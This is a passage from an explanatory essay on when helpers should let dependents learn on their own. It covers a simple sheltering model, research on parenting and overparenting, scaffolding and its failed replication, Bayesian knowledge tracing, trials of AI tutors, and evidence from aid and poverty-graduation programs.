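A smaller version, simplified here from theirs, shows what drives the result. Suppose the child makes an error of size 1. The parent corrects a share *s* of it, where *s* is between 0 (letting go) and 1 (full sheltering). The child then feels only the part that is left, so the loss now is (1 − *s*)². She learns only from the uncorrected part. The part that the parent hid, *s*, is the error she will still make when she is alone, so the later loss is *s*². Let *d* be the importance of the time when the parent is absent, compared with now. The parent wants to make the total as small as possible:

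total loss = (1 − *s*)² + *d* × *s*²

Raising *s* slightly lowers the first term at a rate of 2(1 − *s*) and raises the second at a rate of 2*ds*. The total is smallest where these are equal, which gives

*s* = 1 / (1 + *d*).

Lizzeri and Siniscalchi's general formula gives the same result when the parent supervises for one period and the child ignores her first guess once she has seen a bill.

| Importance of the parent's absence (*d*) | Best share to correct (*s*) | Total loss at the best share | Total loss with full sheltering | Total loss with letting go |
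|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the child's time alone matters nine times as much as the present, the parent should correct only a tenth of the error, and full sheltering does great harm. Most human parents are probably closer to this case, since their children can expect to live for decades after leaving home.

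The best share of a child's error for a parent to correct depends on whether the parent will leave, not on the size of the error. A girl who is $20 out should get twice as much money as one who is $10 out, which is the same proportion of her error. So, at least in this model, a parent who knows far more than the child has no reason to correct a larger share just because the gap is large.

If the parent will never leave, *d* is 0 and the best policy is full sheltering forever, since on these assumptions there is no protective reason to let the child learn anything. Lizzeri and Siniscalchi exclude this case by assuming that the child outlives the parent's supervision, which is safe to assume about human families. A small risk that the guardian might fail changes the best policy only slightly. With *d* at 0.01, the guardian should still correct about 99% of every error. The guardian of the house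 with forty residents, if it is reliable enough, is therefore following the best policy almost exactly.

That leaves only the value of autonomy itself, as in Mill's fallback argument. One can add it to the model by counting the dependent's remaining inability as a loss in its own right, with weight *v*. The total becomes (1 − *s*)² + (*d* + *v*) × *s*², and the best share is 1 / (1 + *d* + *v*). A guardian who never leaves (*d* = 0) but values autonomy at *v* = 1 should correct half of each error.

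A parent with *d* = 1 and *v* = 0 should also correct half, so observing ordinary parents is a poor way to find out why guardians give dependents autonomy. A mother who thinks autonomy is worthless in itself, but knows she will die before her daughter, will behave just like one who values it and worries less about the future. Their behavior would differ only if they never had to leave their children.

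### What studies of parenting have found

The model assumes that children learn from their own mistakes. Psychologists have studied at length how children fare under different kinds of parents, which the model doesn't cover. Much of this work uses Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's *self-determination theory*, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others to thrive.

Autonomy in this theory means acting willingly. It doesn't require self-sufficiency, so a teenager who gladly relies on her parents' advice counts as autonomous. Autonomy-supportive parents consider the child's point of view, let the child make decisions suited to their age and give reasons for their rules. Psychologically controlling parents use guilt, threats and the withdrawal of love. Firm rules don't count as psychological control, so a parent can be both strict and supportive.

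Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, combined 238 studies with 126,423 participants from 38 countries. Autonomy support correlated at 0.30 with children's well-being, and psychological control correlated at 0.26 with their ill-being, such as depression and anxiety. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so differences in autonomy support go with about 9% of the differences in well-being. This is a moderate link by the standards of psychology.

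Supportive parents also tend to be less controlling, so Bradshaw and colleagues then separated the two. The links shrank only a little, to 0.26 for autonomy support and 0.20 for psychological control. Autonomy support therefore seems to be more than the absence of guilt trips and threats.

Bradshaw and colleagues found that neither region, individualism nor respect for hierarchy significantly changed the main links. However, most of the studies came from North America, Europe and parts of Asia, with few from Africa, South America or Oceania. Vite, Patall and Chen (2024), who combined studies of young people, also found a connection between feeling autonomous and well-being in different cultures, but its strength varied. After some statistical adjustments, it was stronger in more collectivistic countries, although some psychologists have argued that autonomy matters mainly in individualistic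 ones.

These results give the hedonist from the last section a reason to care about autonomy, if supporting it makes children happier. They can't show that autonomy is good in itself. Bradshaw and colleagues measured life satisfaction, vitality and positive mood, and say they don't know how far their findings extend to outcomes such as meaning and purpose. They also didn't measure whether the children later managed well alone, which is what the sheltering model is about.

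They also call the choice between protection and autonomy a "false dichotomy," because autonomy support as they define it includes safety and boundaries. This is true of many rules, since explaining a curfew doesn't make it less protective. But a parent still has to decide whether to let a child walk to the store alone, and explaining a refusal won't give her the practice she would get by going.

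Research on *overparenting*, or "helicopter parenting," comes closer to Full Sheltering. Overparenting means solving problems, making decisions and removing obstacles for children old enough to cope, and it is usually defined as well-intentioned. *Overparenting and offspring depression, anxiety, and internalizing symptoms* (Zhang and Ji, 2023) combined 52 studies of 20,357 offspring, whose average age was about 20. Overparenting had a correlation of 0.15 with depression, 0.14 with anxiety and 0.19 with internalizing symptoms, the broader group of inward-directed problems.

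*Associations Between Overparenting and Offspring's Mental Health* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 44 studies and 21,607 people, found similar correlations of 0.20 with depression and 0.16 with anxiety. But overparenting also correlated with slightly *higher* life satisfaction, at 0.09 overall and 0.15 in non-Western countries. It had essentially no connection with subjective well-being, although only three studies had measured this. Hu and colleagues suggest that young people in some cultures take heavy parental involvement as a sign of love. Perhaps some of them, like the residents of the house, are satisfied with an arrangement that isn't doing them much good, but a correlation of 0.09 is too weak to support much of a conclusion either way.

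Researchers have no agreed definition of helicopter parenting and use at least 16 separate questionnaires to measure it, according to *Construct Diversity in Measures of Helicopter Parenting in Emerging Adulthood* (2026). Some questionnaires measure control and others measure misguided support, and the two may affect young people quite differently.

### Which way the cause runs

These correlations may reflect the effects of parenting, but children could also be influencing how their parents behave. A mother may start phoning her son's college because he is anxious. Zhang and Ji cite a 2022 study in which young adults' distress predicted later overparenting. Bradshaw and colleagues likewise expect parents to give a happy child more warmth and freedom. They cite a three-wave study of families which found that gains in autonomy support led to gains in children's self-control, and vice versa.

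Most studies can't separate these possibilities because they measure parent and child only once. This was true of 76% of the studies that Bradshaw and colleagues combined and 83% of those that Hu and colleagues combined. Studies that follow families over time help show whether the parenting or the outcome came first, but something else may still explain both.

Genes could also explain why hovering and anxiety go together. Anxious parents may hover over their children and also pass on a tendency to anxiety, so the link could exist even if hovering did no harm. In most twin studies, identical twins raised in different families are at least 90% as alike, measured by correlation, as those raised together. Some researchers infer that parents have little lasting effect on personality. Lizzeri and Siniscalchi built their model partly to answer them. In it, parents respond to what the child is already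 like, and adoptive parents shelter more because their children differ more from them. Heavier sheltering leaves adopted twins closer to their inborn starting points, and so closer to each other. The model can therefore reproduce the twin results even though parents in it have a large effect. This doesn't show that real parents have as large an effect, but it does show that the twin results alone can't establish that their effect is small.

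Another problem is that the same person often describes both the parenting and the outcome. Most of the overparenting studies asked young adults about their own parents, and someone who is depressed may remember those parents as more intrusive than they were. Bradshaw and colleagues found that psychological control went with children's ill-being when children, mothers or fathers reported the control, but the link was not statistically significant when teachers or trained observers did. They suggest that outsiders miss subtle forms of control, which is plausible, since a parent can make a child feel guilty with a single look. But the pattern could also arise if unhappy families describe each other more harshly.

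An experiment could do more to settle the matter. Researchers could randomly assign some parents to a course in autonomy support and compare their children with those of parents on a waiting list. The children's moods and genes couldn't have affected which parents took the course, so a lasting difference between the groups would be good evidence that the parenting caused it. If researchers also tested how well the children later managed on their own, they would learn something about the sheltering model too.

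## How teachers give help and withdraw it

A teacher can find out in an afternoon what a pupil can do alone, by helping with a few problems and then giving them another to do without help. Parents rarely see so clearly what their child can do without them. But philosophers of education worried first about whether it makes sense to teach independence at all.

### The paradox of teaching independence

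In *The Socratic Method*, a lecture he first gave in 1922, the German philosopher Leonard Nelson (1929) took the goal of education to be rational self-determination, which means acting on one's own insight rather than letting outside influences settle what one does. But teaching is an outside influence, so Nelson thought that educators had to explain how one person can influence another into no longer being influenced, or else give up. The English philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the puzzle sound more absurd by asking how a teacher can "dragoon his pupil into thinking for himself".

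Nelson answered that "outside influence" can mean either stimulating students' minds, as when a teacher asks a class whether a lie can ever be kind, or trying to decide for them what to think, as when a teacher has them write down the correct answer. Minds need stimulation to develop at all, so only the second kind of teaching conflicts with self-determination.

Nelson applied this rule fairly strictly in his own philosophy classes. He never told a student yes or no. He opened by asking whether anyone had a question, and if nobody did, he waited. When students complained that they didn't know what he wanted, he said he wanted nothing. One ethics seminar spent a semester on the question "Is it not stupid to act morally?" and agreed only that the question was badly put. Nelson still had more influence than his rule implies, because he chose which questions the group pursued and ignored the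 ones he found unclear. A teacher who asks a leading question can also determine the answer as firmly as one who states it.

Ryle replied, in a passage Ellerman quotes, that a teacher can't force anyone to think independently. He said teaching seems to require this only because we picture it as putting facts into pupils for them to repeat. Ryle thought that much of what pupils learn is how to do things. A girl who has learned long division can divide numbers that her teacher never wrote on the board, so teaching her to do something untaught isn't contradictory.

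Dewey held that nobody can hand over an idea as an idea. The person who hears it receives another fact, which may prompt her to think the question through or smother her interest in it. For Ellerman, this is why help that builds autonomy has to be indirect. He borrows an example from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, in which a father has ten minutes to teach his child what some English words mean. He can explain a handful of them or show her how to use a dictionary. If he chooses the dictionary, she knows no new words when the ten minutes are up, but his time no longer limits how many she can learn.

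These replies remove the contradiction, but they are not much use to a teacher whose pupil is stuck. Nelson would wait, but many pupils would still be stuck at the end of the lesson.

### The block pyramid

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky offered a way to identify which problems are worth helping with. His *zone of proximal development* is the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with instruction. He imagined two ten-year-olds who both solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old when working alone. With help, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. An ordinary test would give them the same score, but the first child has a zone of four years and the second a zone of one.

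In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross published a close study of someone working in that zone. A tutor taught 30 children, aged three, four and five, to build a pyramid from 21 wooden blocks. Wood (1986), who used the same kind of toy in later work, explains that any peg would fit into any hole, so there were many ways to put the blocks together wrongly. The researchers told the tutor to "let the child pace the task for himself as far as possible," according to *Permanent Scaffolding of Social Expertise*. She gave spoken help first and stepped in with her hands only when that failed.

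| Age | Pairs of blocks the child joined unaided | How often showing worked | How often telling worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 10% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 | About 50% | 63% | 40% |
| 5 | More than 75% | 80% | 57% |

Showing children what to do worked better than telling them at every age. The three-year-olds ignored much of what the tutor said, so much of her work with them was keeping them interested.

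Wood, Bruner and Ross used the term *scaffolding* for support fitted to what a learner can't yet do. Its gradual removal is called *fading*. The tutor in their study got the child interested, simplified the task, kept the child working on it, pointed out what mattered, demonstrated steps and kept frustration down. They warned that a tutor who soothes frustration risks making the child too dependent on her. This is a smaller version of Mrs Fidget's failing, although a tutor can fall into it without needing to be needed.

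The 1976 study describes tutoring but doesn't test it. One tutor taught every child the same way, so nobody could tell whether another way would have worked better.

### More help after failure, less after success

Wood and his colleague David Middleton had also watched mothers teach their four-year-olds to build the pyramid. They sorted the mothers' help into five levels by how much control it took from the child. At the first level, the mother gave a general prompt, such as "Now you make something." At the second, she gave a specific instruction, such as "Get four big blocks." At the third, she pointed at the blocks, and at the fourth, she lined them up so that the child only had to push them together. At the fifth, she did the step herself.

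The mothers whose children later did best alone tended to follow two rules. They gave more help as soon as the child failed, and less the next time if the child succeeded. So if a boy told to get four big blocks picked up a small one, his mother would point to the right ones, and once he had them she would go back to saying very little. Wood called this *contingent* teaching. The rules are harder to follow than they seem, and Wood reported that even a trained experimenter kept to them only about 85% of the time.

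A correlation among mothers doesn't show which way the cause runs, since the rules may be easier to follow with a child who learns quickly. So in 1978 Wood, Middleton and Heather Wood ran an experiment with 32 children. A tutor taught eight of them contingently, and taught the others only by demonstrating, only by talking, or by switching between the two. The contingent group did far better on their own afterwards, with effect sizes of 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations, when psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

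That should have made people suspicious, but nobody directly repeated the experiment for more than 40 years. Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) did so in *What it takes to tutor*, a preregistered study of 285 three-year-olds. By their measure, the new tutors followed the contingent rules about as accurately as the original tutors had (68.9% of the time against 70%). The children taught contingently did no better on their own than the other children.

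The education writer Carl Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, points out that the other three groups performed much as they had in 1978. Only the original contingent group stood out, and its eight children had made unusually many attempts at the task, which may mean they were simply keen. Smit, whom Hendrick interviewed, suspects that three-year-olds often can't focus on a shared task long enough to benefit. In Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, she says scaffolding works less well than people believed and is more complicated than a step-by-step plan, though the result doesn't mean it never works.

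The replication of Wood's 1978 experiment undermines the idea that a teacher can follow a simple rule about when to step in. Wood himself had come to doubt that idea. In a passage that Hendrick quotes, written about 25 years after the experiment, he admitted that he couldn't say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle. Because every child in the replication got some kind of help, it can't show that help is useless or that tutors should never withdraw it.

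### Estimating when a pupil is ready

The contingent rules respond to one success or failure at a time, but a teacher deciding whether to stop helping needs to add up the evidence. *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995 for use in computer tutors, does this with Bayes' rule, the same rule we used earlier to distinguish benevolent guardians from others. It assumes that a pupil either has or hasn't mastered a skill, and it tracks the probability *P* that she has.

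The method needs four numbers. One is the starting value of *P*. *Guess* is the chance that a pupil without the skill gets a problem right, and *slip* is the chance that a pupil with the skill gets one wrong. The *learning rate* is the chance that a pupil without the skill learns it while working on a problem.

After a correct answer,

P(mastered | correct) = *P* × (1 − slip) / [*P* × (1 − slip) + (1 − *P*) × guess].

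After a wrong answer,

P(mastered | wrong) = *P* × slip / [*P* × slip + (1 − *P*) × (1 − guess)].

Call the result *Q*. The pupil may also have learned something from the problem, so the estimate she takes into the next one is

new *P* = *Q* + (1 − *Q*) × learning rate.

Suppose a girl is learning to add fractions. Her starting value is 0.3, the guess rate is 0.2, the slip rate is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.15. She gets the first problem right with no help. Then

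*Q* = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.66,

and the chance that she learned something raises this to 0.71. A second correct answer takes the estimate to 0.93 and a third to 0.99. Tutoring programs often treat 0.95 as mastery, so three unaided successes in a row are enough.

Now suppose that a tutor hints so generously that a pupil without the skill would get the problem right 80% of the time. Guess becomes 0.8, and after the first correct answer

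*Q* = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 = 0.33.

Her correct answer has barely moved the estimate from 0.30. The learning step then raises it to 0.43, but that step would have raised the estimate whatever she answered.

| Correct answers in a row | Estimate if all were unaided | Estimate if all had help | Estimate if nobody marked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
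| 2 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The estimates in the last column rest only on the assumption that pupils learn as they go, and three helped successes raise the estimate hardly any further. The tutor would now learn more from one problem the girl tries without help than from all three helped ones. If she gets it right, the estimate rises from 0.63 to 0.90, and if she doesn't, it falls back to 0.30.

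If the help were good enough that pupils without the skill did as well as pupils with it, a teacher couldn't tell from their helped successes who had the skill. A helper can therefore judge readiness only by holding back. The guardian of the house with forty residents does everything so smoothly that it can't tell, even after decades of good dinners, whether anyone there can cook.

The method is crude. Its basic form doesn't allow for forgetting or half-mastery, and someone has to estimate the four numbers from earlier pupils' answers. It also tracks particular skills, so teachers can use it to judge self-sufficiency only one skill at a time. A high estimate for fractions wouldn't show that the girl can form her own judgement about how to live.

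### Does fading help?

The best reason to withdraw hints even between tests is that guidance can help beginners but hold back people who already know the material. Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and their colleagues called this pattern in experiments on instruction the *expertise reversal effect*. The usual explanation is that knowledgeable learners waste attention on matching the guidance to what they already know.

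Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025) combined experiments that compared high and low assistance for learners with different amounts of prior knowledge. Beginners learned more with high assistance, by about 0.5 standard deviations, while more knowledgeable learners learned more with low assistance, by about 0.4. If the same holds for one person over time, a pupil who keeps getting a beginner's help will eventually learn less because of it. This is an inference, because such experiments mostly compare people at different levels rather than follow one person as the help is reduced.

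The evidence on fading itself is weaker. Brian Belland and colleagues (2017) combined 144 experimental studies of computer-based scaffolding in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with learners from primary school to adulthood. Scaffolding raised scores on cognitive outcomes by 0.46 standard deviations, which puts the average student with scaffolding ahead of about two-thirds of those without it. But the benefit did not detectably depend on whether the program changed its support over time, or on whether it did so on a timetable or in response to the student's performance.

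This is some evidence against the view that fading is what makes scaffolding work. But the comparison is between studies that also differed in subject, age and software, which could easily hide a modest benefit. Still, the evidence that well-designed support helps people learn is much stronger than the evidence that removing it gradually does.

### When AI help disappears

Chatbots have made the question more pressing because they can give nearly unlimited help at any hour. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports the best-known trial. It ran in a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023, with nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes.

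Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took a closed-book exam with very similar problems. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period only. One group had their books and notes. The second also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was given the solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

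The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the averages for the group without AI and the estimated effect of each tool, which together give these scores:

| Practice condition | Score in practice | Score on the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

Compared with students who had only books and notes, those using GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam, a drop of about 0.2 standard deviations. Those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice but no differently on the exam. As in the fractions example, success with help was a poor guide to what students could do without it.

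Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main cause of the problem was students using the chatbot as a "crutch," rather than the chatbot's mistakes. GPT-4 was weak at math by current standards, and when they sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But a more accurate chatbot could make the problem worse, because students could rely on it more easily.

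The students who had used GPT Base didn't notice that they had learned less than their classmates, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Like the residents who tell visitors they are happy, the students were poor judges of how the help affected them.

This study did not test fading, because nobody's help tapered off and GPT Tutor followed the same instructions throughout. The exam also came right after the practice, so the result is weak evidence of lasting harm. The GPT Base students learned less than the others, which is different from losing a skill they already had. Newer randomized trials with 1,222 people had a similar result, however. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu (2026) found that people who had used AI help did worse once they had to work without it and were more likely to give up.

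Withholding answers is not enough to fix this. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 middle schools of Khanmigo, a tutor that prompts students with questions. Its effect on test scores was only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, against 0.32 for human tutoring in an earlier review. Students mostly didn't use it when it might have helped, turning to it in just 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

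Asher and colleagues therefore built a tutor that doesn't wait for students to ask. In their experiment, 400 adults practiced turning word problems about fences into equations. The 99 who had the tutor chatted with it after each attempt, and it asked questions to guide them toward the right answer. They resolved 64% of their errors this way and scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on matching test questions than people who read explanations of the right answer. Asher and colleagues had predicted no benefit, which makes the finding more persuasive. The session took nearly twice as long, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

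Ordinary chatbots behave differently. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), more than 95% of a general-purpose assistant's replies to students explained something or solved the problem outright. But students who got more scaffolding from it didn't do consistently better in their exams when the analysis controlled for their earlier grades and how they used the chatbot.

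A programming tutor called CoMeT comes closest to a modern version of Wood's two rules. In *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 131 adults use CoMeT for one Python task, an unrestricted assistant for another, and a tutor that only asked questions for a third. CoMeT begins by pointing a stuck learner to where the answer lies. If that fails, it gives a narrower hint, then a contrasting example, and finally makes the decision itself and moves on. As soon as the learner uses the help, CoMeT returns to the lightest level of help.

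People found CoMeT less frustrating than the question-only tutor. It also gave away the full answer less often, in one session in sixteen compared with one in six for the question-only tutor, which was instructed never to do so. Hou and colleagues compared the demands on learners, what they handed over and their frustration, so we can't tell from the experiment who could program better afterwards.

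Wood could watch a child push two blocks together, but a chatbot that asks a learner a question often gets no clear answer. The learner changes the program without replying or writes about something else. Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions when CoMeT reduced its help. Learners tended to keep going without the help if their last turn had dealt with the decision they were stuck on, even when what they wrote was shallow.

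## How aid can help people to help themselves

Unlike a teacher, an aid agency may have to wait ten years to find out whether people can manage without its help, and by then its staff have usually moved on. David Ellerman, an economist and philosopher who once advised the World Bank, thinks the way aid agencies are set up makes them bad at helping people become independent. He argued this at length in *Helping People Help Themselves* (2005), and his 2025 article applies the same theory to helping in general.

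### Overriding and undercutting

In Ellerman's theory, help does harm when the helper's will replaces the recipient's. In *overriding help*, the helper decides what the recipient should do and uses rewards and penalties to make sure it happens. Ellerman compares such helpers to people in a helicopter above a maze, who can see the way out and push those inside toward it with carrots and sticks.

In his chapter of *Capacity for development* (Fukuda-Parr, Lopes and Malik, 2002), Ellerman says that many reforms required as a condition of loans are like icebergs. The new law is the visible tip, and the habits and attitudes that would make it work are under the water. A government can abolish a tax overnight, because taxpayers will happily stop paying it, but it can't create a habit of repaying loans that way. His example in *Helping self-help* (Ellerman, 2007) is Russia after communism, which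 tried to leap straight to new institutions that outside experts had designed. He thinks the leap failed and that Russia would have succeeded sooner by building gradually on the institutions it had. Russia had many other troubles in those years, so the case illustrates his theory but is weak evidence for it.

*Undercutting help* removes the reason or the chance to act for oneself, without anyone giving orders. Because recipients get the help only while they are in need, it gradually becomes a reward for staying in need. Ellerman compares this to insurance so generous that people stop taking precautions.

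His most interesting example is the Marshall Plan, the American program that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. Robert Marjolin, a French official who helped run it, wrote in 1952 that the aid had been necessary but was also "a factor destructive of willpower," because governments that could always turn to Washington would put off the hard decisions needed to support themselves. The aid wound down soon afterwards, partly because of the Korean War, so nobody found out how much damage a longer program would have done.

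The guardian of the house with forty residents undercuts them without overriding them.

### Why the help has to be indirect

Ellerman argues that helpers have to find out what people are already trying to do and make it easier. A government that reforms its courts only to get a loan will do it half-heartedly and stop when the money stops. Supplying a better motive wouldn't fix this, because the motive would still come from the helper.

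In his example, parents give their daughter $100, and a bus ticket to visit her aunt and uncle costs $50. If they attach no conditions and she buys the ticket, they learn that she wanted to go. If they give her the money only on condition that she goes, they learn nothing about what she wants.

The Highlander Folk School in Tennessee gave indirect help on a larger scale. In the 1950s and 1960s, community groups came there to plan and to learn from one another, but the school gave them no money. One of its projects taught adults on the sea islands off the Carolinas to read. A teacher wrote down the stories her pupils told her, and they learned to read their own words. The idea spread across the South as the Citizenship Schools, which later contributed to the campaign for voting rights.

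Ellerman admits that responding to local initiative works "on day 1, but not on day 2." Once people hear that an agency pays for local projects, they invent projects to suit the agency. He suggests asking recipients to match the agency's money or to pay for the first stage themselves, like an insurance deductible. This makes sense for a town council, but a widow who owns two chickens can't afford to pay for a project's first stage.

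Ellerman also allows that some direct help works well. A child who gets a vaccine is protected whatever anyone's motives were. He complains that agencies treat vaccination as the typical case when most of their work involves changing institutions and habits.

### Helpers who live off need

Ellerman borrows a darker explanation from Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic. In the 1970s, Illich charged that doctors, teachers, social workers and other helping professionals create the needs they serve. In his account, a profession that taught people to manage alone would put itself out of work. Professionals instead find more and more needs and disabilities to attend to, and their clients come to see themselves as unable to cope.

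Like Mrs Fidget, a profession needs to be needed, if only to pay its members. But Illich's charge that professions create needs is hard to test, since discovering real problems also makes the list of known needs longer. A doctor who finds high blood pressure in a man who felt fine turns him into a patient, but may also prevent a stroke. Helpers reveal more by what they do once a need has gone. After vaccines defeated polio in the United States, the March of Dimes, the charity founded to fight it, turned to birth defects. This can be seen as an organization looking for a reason to exist or as a good use of a good organization.

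### A test with cows and goats

"Graduation" programs pursue Ellerman's goal but break several of his rules, which makes them a good test of his theory. BRAC, a large Bangladeshi aid organization, designed the original for the poorest households in a village. Each household picks a productive asset from a list, usually livestock. It also gets training, regular home visits, a small allowance of food or cash for some months, and usually a savings account. The allowance is partly meant to keep the family from having to sell or eat the animals. The support ends after about two years.

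This support is temporary and has a set end date. But it starts with money, outsiders choose the household's tasks, and a field officer visits to check that they are being done. If such help overrides people's own motives, we would expect them to keep the animals healthy during the months of visits and neglect them afterwards.

*A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2015) reports randomized trials with 10,495 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. At the end of the program, households offered it were doing better on all ten main measures, including consumption, food security and mental health. A year later they were still ahead on eight, and the gains in consumption had barely shrunk. The program cost on average as much as a household's baseline consumption, but the estimated benefits exceeded the costs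 in five of the six countries.

One year is a short time in which to test whether households have become independent. Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2020), in *Long-term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, followed the Indian households for ten years. The charity running the program had almost no contact with them after the first 18 months.

| Time since the transfer | Monthly income, households not offered the program | Monthly income, households offered it | Difference |
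|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $144 | $170 | $26 |
| 3 years | $271 | $313 | $42 |
| 7 years | $412 | $617 | $205 |
| 10 years | $497 | $680 | $183 |

Amounts are in 2018 dollars, adjusted for local prices. Only 266 of the 514 households offered the aid accepted it, and the averages include those that refused, so the gain for those that took part was probably larger. MIT's *A “big push” to lift people out of poverty* conservatively estimates that the benefits were 4.33 times the costs.

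At first the extra income came mostly from the animals. By the third year families had opened small businesses as well, and by the tenth much of it came from relatives who had moved away for work, often to more distant cities than migrants from other families did. Nobody had trained the families for that, so like Ryle's pupil with her long division, they had gone beyond what they were taught, or at least had gained the means to use what they already knew.

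The results aren't always this good. Barker, Karlan and colleagues (2024) found in *The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multifaceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia* that much of the advantage had gone after seven years. Families in the program had mostly kept their gains, but families outside the program were catching up. That is disappointing for a donor who wanted a permanent lead, but it doesn't suggest that the aid made families dependent, because dependent families should have fallen back when it ended.

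These trials are evidence against the broadest version of Ellerman's theory, that help led by money and outside experts can't leave people able to manage on their own. They fit a narrower version better, because the households chose their assets and the help was temporary.

### A threshold about one cow high

A single cow can make a lasting difference to a poor household because it may be enough to lift the household out of a poverty trap. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) argues that many of the poorest households are in such a trap. Using 11 years of data from BRAC's program in rural Bangladesh, it estimates that the threshold for escaping is about $504 in productive assets, at local prices. A typical cow was worth $488.

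Most of these women had almost nothing when the program began. The cow lifted about two-thirds of the households above the threshold. The rest fell just short, typically by around $16, roughly the price of a cart or a shed. Over the next four years, households above the threshold increased their assets by 16% on average, while those below it lost 14%.

The likely mechanism is that a woman with a cow and a cart can take milk to a distant market and get a better price. She feeds the cow well, raises calves and eventually buys some land. A woman with a cow but no cart earns less from it. She may not be able to keep it healthy, or she may decide it isn't worth the trouble, sell it and go back to casual labor. She can't rent a cart for one day a week or borrow the money to buy one, so a gap of $16 can determine whether she ends up buying land or returning to casual labor.

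Balboni and colleagues describe this with an equation for how assets change over time. In a simplified version with invented numbers, every household loses a fifth of its assets each year, as animals die and tools wear out. A household with fewer than 10 units of assets can save 1 unit a year. A household with 10 or more can run a proper business and save 3. Then

next year's assets = 0.8 × this year's assets + savings.

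| Year | Household starting with 9 units | Household starting with 11 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 11.8 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 12.4 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 13.4 |
| Eventually | 5.0 | 15.0 |

The two families may be equally clever and hardworking. They started 2 units apart and end up 10 apart because they began on different sides of the threshold. Without a threshold, if every household could save 2 units a year whatever it owned, both would end up at 10, and the effect of any one-off gift would eventually wear off.

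The evidence for the real threshold is good but not conclusive. BRAC's researchers randomly chose which areas got the program first, but not which women owned carts, so those who already had one may have been better at business. Balboni and colleagues checked this in several ways. Among households that didn't get a cow, those with slightly more assets did no better afterwards, and the pattern held when the researchers accounted for education and health. They also found that women with some schooling, or in villages where cows earned more, needed fewer assets to escape poverty, so the threshold depends partly on skills and surroundings.

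Other places may not have a poverty trap either. If Ethiopian families caught up without the program, most of them can't have been trapped. Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma are similarly cautious about India because consumption more than doubled there even among families never offered the program.

### How much help, and for how long

Where there is a threshold, the size of each transfer matters more than the total given over the years. In the simplified model, a single gift of 6 units takes a household that has settled at 5 up to 11, and it then climbs to 15 with no further help. If an agency instead gives the household 1 unit every year, its assets rise toward 10 but never reach it. When the aid stops after twenty years, the agency has spent 20 units, and the household's assets fall back to 5.

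As a visitor might conclude, the aid had in a sense made this family dependent, because it was too small to let them stop needing it. Nobody had lost the will to work. Stingy help that goes on too long can produce the same symptoms as the prolonged, generous help Ellerman warns about.

Balboni and colleagues estimate that a transfer worth just over 80% of a person's annual consumption would have moved every household in their sample past the threshold. India's rural job guarantee, worth about 13%, or a typical first microloan, worth 18% to 30%, would have moved fewer than a fifth of them past it. A cheaper graduation program in rural Ethiopia also fell short. Three years after it started, *Can a light touch graduation model enhance livelihood outcomes* (2023) found some gains in assets and savings from a version with a $374 transfer, but VoxDev's *Can simpler cheaper poverty graduation programs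 still deliver* reports no gain in consumption and no general escape from poverty.

None of this shows that a big push works for whole countries. Ellerman cites the economist Albert Hirschman's objection that a country able to plan and absorb a huge investment program would hardly be underdeveloped. The objection applies less to a family looking after a cow, because that takes much less organization.

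### The case for much less aid

Ellerman concludes in his book that the best strategy for development is to cut development assistance drastically, so that the initiative passes from helpers to recipients. Some evidence supports him. In a *Lancet* study, Chunling Lu and colleagues (2010) estimated that for every dollar of health aid a government received, it cut its own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14. Finance ministers may have had sensible uses for the money, but the aid partly replaced what they would have spent on health anyway.

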